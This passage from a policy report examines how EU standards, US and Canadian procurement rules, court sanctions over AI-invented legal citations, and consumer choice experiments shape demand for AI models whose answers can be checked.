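### Technical standards

What providers must do in practice will depend heavily on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU formally recognizes a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the standards before they had to comply.

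The drafting committee has planned one standard on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. This split makes it less likely that either will specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for a more interpretable model. The Act itself sets no figure. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a provider could defend a slightly less accurate but more interpretable model. A provider with an opaque model can also comply, by reporting good test results under the accuracy standard and attaching explanation tools under the transparency standard.

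### Better models or more paperwork

Rudin, who advocates interpretable models in lending, objected in 2019 that the GDPR requires only an explanation, not an interpretable model. The CJEU has since partly addressed her concern by requiring the explanation to cover the method actually applied, but a company can still explain an opaque model after the fact. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes mostly cosmetic because they delay the burden without reducing it. Both criticisms could be right, because a rule can be expensive to follow without changing the model.

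The argument that such duties reward checkable models depends on opaque models costing more to explain. A company with a simple additive score can answer every request with the same short calculation, while a company with an opaque model has to test its explanation method, defend it against complaints, and perhaps show its formula to a court. The more people ask for explanations, the more a company saves by using the simple model. CJEU rulings also make secrecy less valuable, and Rudin identified secrecy as one of the main reasons companies prefer opaque models.

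SCHUFA is the best example of a company that changed its product. In 2026 it introduced a new score that adds up points for twelve published criteria, so people can recalculate their own results. OQ had asked for much the same information eight years earlier. The CJEU's rulings probably contributed to the change, but SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism, and the rulings did not require it to go this far.

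It is harder to tell whether SCHUFA gave up any accuracy, because outsiders lack the repayment records needed to compare the new score with the old ones. A score with fewer inputs usually predicts somewhat less well, but lenders can combine it with their own data, which may make up for part of any loss. Beyond this case, there is little evidence that European law has led companies to choose different models, and compliance with Articles 13 and 14 cannot have produced any yet.

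## Government purchasing: what agencies ask of AI suppliers

A government can ask for checkable answers in its contracts without passing a law. It has a strong reason to do so, because people can often sue when an agency relies on a wrong answer to cut their benefits or end their jobs. Teachers in Houston sued over scores that nobody outside the supplier could check.

### Houston's teacher scores

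The Houston Independent School District bought teacher ratings from the software company SAS. The product, EVAAS, used pupils' earlier test results to estimate how well they should have done, and rated each teacher by the difference between that estimate and the pupils' actual results. The district used the ratings to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

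The district would not correct individual mistakes either. It told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and might change everyone else's score.

In May 2017 a federal judge considered whether this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, such as a job under contract. He let the claim proceed because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He dismissed their other constitutional claims and did not make SAS publish its method. He wrote that if an agency bases such decisions on a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret.

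The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while the scores remained unverifiable, and it paid $237,000 in legal fees. It had already stopped buying EVAAS. In June 2016 the school board split 3–3 on whether to renew the contract, worth about $680,000, so the contract lapsed.

Houston is a clear example of a public buyer giving up a product that people could not check, although the board voted before the ruling and the lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons. It is weaker evidence that a buyer will accept lower accuracy, because nobody knew how accurate the scores were, so we can't tell whether the district lost anything by dropping them. SAS kept its method secret and continued to sell EVAAS elsewhere.

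### The federal memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies and has issued three memoranda on AI since April 2025. In the first, M-25-21, OMB told agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must provide human oversight and a way to appeal, according to the National Law Review, and must publish their reasons if they waive any of the practices. A checkable answer would help an official who hears an appeal, but these duties fall on the agency, not its supplier.

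The second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers purchasing. In it, OMB director Vought (2025) defines explainability as an agency's ability to provide "evidence or reasons for system output". This definition is broad enough to include checkable answers. However, Vought only encourages agencies to seek documents that support explainability, and only "where appropriate".

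He is much firmer about testing. Agencies must test products before buying them, as far as practicable, and their contracts must allow regular testing afterwards. Agencies must use their own data for independent tests, and this data should resemble the data in real use and stay hidden from the supplier.

A hidden test measures accuracy well, but it can put checkable products at a disadvantage. A supplier that gives up some accuracy to make its answers checkable will do worse than a competitor that doesn't, unless the agency also measures how many errors its staff catch. The criteria Vought suggests for comparing bids include ease of switching suppliers, open-source licenses and transparent prices, but not checkable answers.

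OMB issued the third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), OMB requires contracts for language models to address two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

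- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card or a similar summary
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

OMB thus made model cards a standard request in the same month that ONC proposed dropping them for health software.

An agency that wants more may also ask about training, test results and product features. One of these features makes a model cite the sources of its answers. This is the only item in M-26-04 that would help an official check a particular answer, and no agency has to ask for it. Vought also advises agencies to avoid making suppliers disclose sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

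Suppliers have some reason to take the principles seriously, because OMB wants contracts to make compliance a condition of payment. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. But Lawfare argues that the administration has not imposed the "pretty harsh" consequences that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described to a Senate subcommittee. The memorandum will also expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

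### A clause that asks for sources and steps

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many federal agencies buy software. Early in 2026 it proposed a standard clause for AI purchases, and the draft, the General Services Administration's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further towards checkable answers than any of the OMB memoranda. It applied to systems that reason in steps, retrieve documents or carry out tasks. Such a system had to provide at least:

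- a summary of its intermediate actions and decision points
- its reasons for passing a request to one model and not another
- the method it used to find information, with direct links to the sources and relevant excerpts from them

Links and excerpts let an official check some claims quickly. A summary of steps is less useful because it can be accurate and still leave out the step that went wrong.

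Suppose a travel office asks a model how much to reimburse an employee for meals on a four-day trip. The daily rate is $80, but the first and last days are reimbursed at 75%, so the right answer is $280. The model overlooks the 75% rule and answers $320. It links to the table of rates, quotes the $80 entry, and summarizes its work as "found the daily rate and applied it to the length of the trip". This answer would arguably satisfy the draft. A clerk who followed the link would find the correct rate and might approve the payment. If the model had instead written out "4 × $80", a clerk who knew the rule would have seen the mistake.

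The table sorts what the memoranda and the first draft of the clause ask of suppliers.

| Item | Where it appears | Kind of demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, use policy and user guides | M-26-04 | Documentation | Agencies must request it |
| Access for the agency's own tests | M-25-22 | Documentation | Required contract term |
| Information for an impact assessment | M-25-22 | Documentation | Expected for high-impact uses |
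| Tools for recording how the system processes government data | GSA draft | Record of use | Required in draft |
| Summary of steps and reasons for choosing a model | GSA draft | Record of use and explanation | Required in draft |
| Links to sources, with excerpts | GSA draft | Checkable answer, in part | Required in draft |
| Feature that makes the model cite sources | M-26-04 | Checkable answer, in part | Optional |

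A developer could meet the last three demands without retraining its main model. Search software can supply the links, and a second model can write the summary, in the same way that a lender can attach an explanation tool to an opaque credit model.

### How suppliers responded

GSA's revised draft, published in June 2026, narrowed the clause to language models but still called for tools for human oversight and traceability, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). At a public hearing in July, some commenters went further than GSA and said that access to a model's full reasoning traces would be better than summaries of its steps, which they warned could give officials a false sense of security, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

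Companies that sell to the government wanted GSA to require less. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), pointed out that most of them resell or adapt other companies' models. These sellers cannot force a model's developer to disclose its intermediate steps, because the large developers do not negotiate their terms. The coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with the developers itself and publish a list of those that had agreed.

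When an agency buys AI through a reseller, the reseller can add a search tool or keep better records, but only the developer can retrain the model. This is a serious obstacle to using public contracts to change models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also objected to a separate duty to improve models by checking them against verified facts. It argued that this duty, read literally, would force contractors to build a special government version of each commercial model.

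The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that complying with the neutrality principles could make models less accurate, but it gave no measurements. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected mainly to the neutrality principles and to possible limits on open-source AI. This may mean that large companies expected the traceability rules to cost them little.

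According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The drafts are therefore better evidence of what GSA was willing to ask for than of what suppliers must now do. The clause is less than two months old, which is too recent for it to have affected how anyone trains a model.

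### Canada's levels and Britain's records

Canada ties the explanation to the harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and became binding on new federal systems in April 2020. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels. The original directive set these duties:

| Level | Effects of the decision | Explanation owed |
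|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | A general account of common results, for example on a website |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | On request, after a refusal |
| III | Lasting and hard to reverse | With every refusal |
| IV | Permanent | With every refusal |

At levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision. The break-even model supports this design because checking is worth more when a missed error does more damage. A 2023 revision clarified that the explanation should cover the main factors behind the decision, much like an American lender's notice of refusal, but need not include the calculation.

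The directive has stronger rules on access. A department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to inspect and test it, and to let outside reviewers do so when an audit or court case requires it. Houston did not have these rights over EVAAS.

An agency can limit the need for explanations by restricting what an opaque model decides, instead of asking for a model that is easier to check. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses a model to sort visitor visa applications and approve the eligibility of some routine ones. The model never refuses an application or recommends a refusal, so an officer makes every decision that an applicant might challenge. The department began this in 2018, before the directive existed, so the directive cannot have caused it.

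Compliance with the directive is hard to measure. By spring 2024, departments had published only 18 impact assessments, while academic researchers had counted about 300 uses of AI across the federal government. Many of those uses did not involve decisions the directive covers, so the gap overstates the number of violations, but 18 assessments is still few after four years.

The United Kingdom asks only for documentation. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a description of each tool, including its purpose, supplier, data, risks and human oversight. The government made the records compulsory for its central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 public bodies had published 33 records, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized as too few. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, roughly 32 of 87 public bodies already used AI, and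 many of them probably had more than one tool. Departments have published more records since, but their slow start suggests that even a documentation requirement needs enforcement.

### What agencies choose when they buy

Public buyers sometimes adopt scores that people can check. New Jersey's courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. It adds up points for nine published factors, such as age and past convictions, so a defense lawyer can recalculate a client's score. A private foundation paid to develop it, so the courts got a checkable tool without asking a commercial supplier to give anything up.

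Other courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider it at sentencing as long as they received warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive. Two years later, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions predicted new offenses about as well. The courts that used COMPAS would therefore have lost little accuracy by switching to a formula that anyone could check, which makes it harder to believe that agencies would switch when the loss was large.

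Federal agencies have mostly bought general-purpose models on price and capability. In August 2025 GSA arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1 per agency for a year, and Google's for less than 50 cents. The developers presumably hoped to win lasting customers. At those prices, agencies were not paying for checkable answers.

The government has used its buying power over other matters. In early 2026 it ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The dispute was about the Pentagon's demand to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", not about whether officials could check its answers.

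No public record shows that a government contract has led a developer to train a general-purpose model differently so that its answers are easier to check. There is also no well-documented award in which explainability decided the winner. Such an award may exist, since agencies rarely publish their detailed scoring and Vought allows them to use suppliers' disclosures when comparing offers.

### How much buying power governments have

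Official figures do not show how much governments spend on language models, but a few contracts indicate the scale. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the Pentagon would have supplied only about 1.5% of it even if it had spent the full $200 million within a year. OMB's purchasing rules exempt national security systems, so they may not cover some of the largest contracts.

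Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, of which $400 million (2%) comes from governments. If it made its main model's answers easier to check, and the lower accuracy reduced its other sales by 1%, it would lose $196 million a year. Governments would have to pay 49% more to cover that loss. If the developer instead offered a separate explainer that cost $20 million a year, governments would have to pay only 5% more, and private customers would keep the more accurate model.

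## Legal research tools: court sanctions and linked citations

American courts mostly let lawyers choose their own AI tools, and they set no requirements for how the models work, but they hold whoever signs a court filing responsible for its contents. A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose money, a client or the right to practice, so much of L (the loss from a missed error in the break-even model) falls on the person who picks the tool. If liability alone can create demand for checkable answers, it should do so in legal research.

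### The duty to verify

In federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A judge can penalize a lawyer who breaks the rule, but only as much as needed to deter a repeat. The rule is decades older than language models and applies in the same way whether a mistake came from a junior colleague or a chatbot.

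The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, how much checking a lawyer needs to do under the opinion depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer with a reliable tool might therefore check less, but would still be responsible for any error they missed.

Some courts have made the duty more explicit. In 2026 one state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered and rejected a certification rule for AI.

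The first widely reported sanction came in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge asked for copies. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. The lawyers then filed the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

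In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making false statements to the court, so he was punishing more than a failure to check. The citations were easy to check, since anyone with a legal database could have looked up the case names and found nothing.

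### How many cases, and how large the penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It listed 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many entries record a warning and no penalty.

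Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, when the database held 2,184 cases, and counted the American entries.

| American entries, October 12, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' cases with a recorded payment | 158 |

The median payment in the lawyers' cases was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including both fines and the legal fees that some lawyers had to reimburse. The number of lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the date of the count.

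A $3,000 payment is about ten hours' work for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. Suspension costs far more. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney for being dishonest about four invented cases and for other violations. Clients can suffer too. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for one lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

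The chance that a careless lawyer will be caught is hard to estimate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Many of those lawsuits involved no AI, so the risk for a lawyer who files unchecked AI text is higher than that, perhaps much higher. Clio also acknowledges that some false citations go unnoticed.

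Unlike the loan officers and nurses in earlier sections, lawyers also face an opponent who gains by finding their mistakes. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations. Opponents and judges do this checking at their own expense unless a court orders repayment.

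### From a question to a linked answer

The main legal research companies sell tools based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents before a language model writes an answer. Suppose a lawyer asks whether employers in a certain region must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The tool works roughly as follows:

1. It turns the question into a search. This may use keywords, or it may use an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
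2. It searches a database of court decisions and statutes and keeps the passages that match best.
3. It gives those passages to a language model together with the question.
4. The model drafts an answer, and the tool links its claims to the documents.

A model without retrieval has to answer from what it learned in training, which may include little or nothing about an obscure case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a closed-book exam, and retrieval to an open-book one.

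The passages that help the model answer correctly are the same ones the lawyer needs to check the answer. A retrieval tool can therefore avoid the trade-off that Kirchner and colleagues measured, because its developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

A link saves a lawyer the work of finding the source. Suppose a lawyer files five briefs a month with 20 citations each, and it takes three minutes to find a decision by name but one minute to open it from a link. The links save 200 minutes a month, worth $500 if the lawyer's time costs $150 an hour. With or without links, the lawyer still has to read each decision closely enough to see whether it supports the brief, and this is the step a busy lawyer is most tempted to skip. It might take another ten minutes per decision, or almost 17 hours a month.

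### What a link reveals

A legal answer can make three main kinds of error in using sources, and a link helps readers catch one kind much more than the other two.

| Error | What happens when the lawyer follows the link | What the lawyer must do to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| The source is invented | There is no document to open | Try the link or look up the name |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | A genuine decision opens | Read the decision and compare it with the claim |
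| The tool missed an important source | Every linked decision may be genuine and accurately described | Search again independently |

In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's AI tool cited a real case for the claim that a court had recognized players' full ownership rights over what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced. Someone who glanced at the decision would have found almost the same words.

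When asked about abortion law, LexisNexis's tool applied a legal test from the Supreme Court decision *Casey* and linked to a later case that described *Casey*. The later case was real and still valid, and LexisNexis's citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, marked it as sound. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, and the answer omitted the decision that overruled it.

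Magesh and colleagues argue that errors like these may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only if "hallucination" means an invented source. LexisNexis (2024) replied, "our promise to you is not perfection", and said it guaranteed the linked citations but not the accuracy of every answer.

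A tool can also leave out a link that the lawyer needs to catch an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after drafting the answer and suppressed any that Westlaw had marked as bad law. The lawyer would then see no warning and have no link to the case.

### Did linked sources cost accuracy?

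Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these products in the spring of 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. They graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for an important claim.

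| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4, the general model used for comparison, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. GPT-4 was therefore accurate on at most 57%, so Lexis's tool was both easier to check and more accurate. The results for the other two tools, both owned by Thomson Reuters, are less clear. They answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy.

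The test disadvantaged GPT-4, which had no internet access and had instructions not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. All four products are also long out of date. The result still shows that retrieval did not guarantee a good answer, even when the tool had the right documents in its database.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested how the tools affect people's work. In a randomized trial, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analyzing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that had no retrieval.

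Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them faster on most tasks. The students' legal analysis was deeper with o1-preview, but some of their work contained hallucinations. With Vincent, they produced about as many hallucinations as they did without AI. The counts were small. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), published by Vincent's maker, vLex, reports 11 hallucinations with o1-preview in up to 254 pieces of work. vLex also advertised that Vincent's users hallucinated less than people working without AI, a stronger conclusion than the researchers drew from such small numbers.

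Students who used the tool with sources missed out on some analytical depth, but this is weak evidence that adding links reduces depth. The two products were built on different models, and o1-preview's advantage probably came from its extra reasoning rather than from its lack of links. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. LexisNexis's current product appears to do so, since it reportedly runs on general models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (Vaquill).

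The most recent large independent comparison appears to be Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested four products from July 2025 on 200 research questions: ChatGPT and three specialized tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied the questions and model answers, which the vendors did not see in advance. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing which product it came from.

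The specialized tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialized tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. All four products scored higher than a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Vals AI discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is its customer.

These results leave out Westlaw and Lexis, the two products that dominate the market, so lawyers have no recent independent figures for them. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. Vaquill, which competes with both products, says that Westlaw declined to take part and Lexis withdrew.

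ChatGPT did well partly because it searches the web by default, as LLRX points out. It had retrieval and links of its own, so the test compared curated legal databases with the open web. None of the three studies tested the same model with and without linked sources, so none directly measured whether making answers easier to check makes them less accurate. Still, adding linked sources did not clearly reduce accuracy in any of them, and accuracy rose in the Lexis result. A developer would have good reason to use retrieval even if no customer ever opened a link.

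However, limiting a tool to sources it can cite also limits the questions it can answer. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by its company's lawyers and left most questions without a complete answer. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes could not find the decision it needed, said so, and answered from its general knowledge. These answers earned partial credit, which a tool that refused to answer without a source would not have received.

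### Prices and the choice of tools

Comparing what lawyers pay for a tool with reliable links and for an equally accurate chatbot would help to show what checkability is worth to them, but there is little usable evidence on prices. Vaquill found no clear list prices for Westlaw's or Lexis's AI products, and says that firms have to buy them through a sales process rather than signing up online. Even an exact price would not isolate the value of the links, because the subscriptions include the legal database and the citator, which law firms were paying for long before language models.

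Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for the legal AI company Casetext in 2023, which shows it expected strong demand for AI in legal research. Its marketing appeals to lawyers' fear of liability. *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, which Ju wrote for Thomson Reuters, compares the company's product with Claude and ChatGPT. It emphasizes authoritative content and "defensibility", meaning how well a lawyer could justify relying on the answer.

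Many lawyers use general tools anyway. Hicks cites a 2026 survey by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms, in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work. They may still use Westlaw or Lexis too, for example by drafting with ChatGPT and looking up the cases there. No good data show how many have switched in either direction, or whether news of a sanction makes firms buy specialized tools.

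The people in Charlotin's database most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill found that 117 of the cases involving American lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell from these counts which kind of tool is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each, and most of the cases don't name a tool.

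### Whether lawyers check

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The same month, two other courts imposed sanctions of $2,500 each over filings that cited invented cases. Charlotin lists a LexisNexis product as the tool used for those filings. If Charlotin is right, the lawyers were paying for a service that would have let them look up each case in seconds.

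Penalties do not always change behavior. An Alabama lawyer promised the state's supreme court that he would not cite another invented case, then cited one in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Stanford CIS (2025) found that most of the lawyers in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers may be the least able to afford an expensive research subscription, and they often have no colleague to review a draft.

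The database can't show how often lawyers check, because nobody records the filings in which a lawyer caught the mistake in time. The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, although Charlotin may still find more from recent months. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the number is falling mostly because models invent fewer citations, not because lawyers have become more careful.

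The errors that remain are harder to find. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer can no longer rule out most errors by confirming that each case exists.

Lawyers can also buy checking tools separately or use free ones. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing AI's work with court records. A lawyer can run such a checker on a brief from any model, including one that provides no links, so fear of sanctions need not affect the choice of model. But someone usually still has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument.

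## What buyers choose when checkability has a price

The prices of legal research tools don't show what a lawyer would pay to be able to check an answer. An experiment can isolate this by offering people products that differ only in price, accuracy or explanation. Most experiments have tested explanations of how a model decides, which may not help anyone check its answer. The results also depend on whether an experiment measures stated preference, which is what people say they would choose, or revealed preference, which is what they choose when they have something to lose.

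### How a conjoint study finds a price

König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, studied what more than 1,000 people in Germany wanted from a personal AI assistant. They used a choice-based conjoint analysis, in which respondents choose repeatedly between products with different combinations of features and prices, and never have to price a feature directly. Researchers then use a statistical model to infer from these choices how much weight people gave each feature.

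Suppose the model finds that explanations add 0.6 to an assistant's appeal and that each extra euro a month takes away 0.3. Both numbers are invented. Dividing one by the other gives the value of explanations, €2 a month. If two assistants are otherwise identical and the explainable one costs p euros more, the usual formula for the share of people who choose it is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.6 − 0.3p))

About 65% would choose the explainable assistant at the same price, 50% if it cost €2 more, and 35% if it cost €4 more.

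The German respondents valued explainable AI, but even a minor cost made it no longer appealing. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand will hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation is needed. Their conclusion about demand may hold only for products like the personal assistant in this study. A personal assistant's mistake usually does its user little harm, and the break-even model predicts that people will pay little for checking when L, the loss from a missed error, is small. The case for regulation needs a further argument, for example that opaque assistants harm people other than their users. Without one, a low willingness to pay may simply mean that people have little use for the explanations.

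In the conjoint study *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), respondents judged which type of explanation a hypothetical loan applicant would want. They preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual explanation when the loan was approved, but no format did significantly better than the others when it was refused. Respondents therefore showed no clear preference for the counterfactual explanations that the CJEU suggested for people like CK.

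### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. People wanted explanations when they didn't have to give up anything for them. In one study, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in 20 uses. The median rating was 4 out of 5, with a high of 5 for reviewing parole and a low of 2 for organizing pictures. In another study, ratings fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

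The researchers then had people choose a point on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was the reverse. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. They leaned slightly further when the stakes were high, which is also when people in the earlier studies had cared most about explanations.

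Some of this preference probably comes from the wording. The AI at the explainable end of the slider was described as "not at all accurate", and hardly anyone would want that. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more valuable.

In the break-even model, higher stakes (a larger L) favor the checkable product only if checking catches many more errors. The participants learned only that they could understand how the AI reached its decisions, and nothing suggested that this would help them find mistakes. If they assumed that it would not, the effect of high stakes on their answers is consistent with the model.

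Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, offered more realistic options. They asked 468 people, mostly in Britain, to imagine choosing a system for an organization. One system was fully transparent and 75% accurate, another partly transparent and 85% accurate, and the third opaque and 95% accurate. The average and spread of the answers imply that about a third of participants chose each system. Those who chose the fully transparent one said they would give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for it, the same gap that Kirchner and colleagues measured.

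The odds of choosing a more accurate system were almost twice as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or lending. For participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, the fitted model implies that about 41% would choose the 95% system in medicine and 27% in lending. Describing performance as accuracy rather than errors made no significant difference. People who generally trusted automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

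Two British citizens' juries reached similar conclusions after much longer discussion. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, each jury of 18 people met for five days and compared systems for two medical and two non-medical uses. The jurors favored accuracy in medicine. In the other cases they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation could help people improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant might benefit in this way even if the decision was correct, and the break-even model leaves out that benefit.

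### Cost estimators at a carmaker

Professionals may choose differently from the public because they have to defend their answers at work. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied 40 employees of a German carmaker who estimate what new cars will cost to make. Each employee chose one of three models to estimate the new cost of a car after a planning team had changed its design. They did this for 16 versions of the task, making 640 choices in total.

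| Model | Average error (normalized) | Explainability, rated out of 7 | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past products | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

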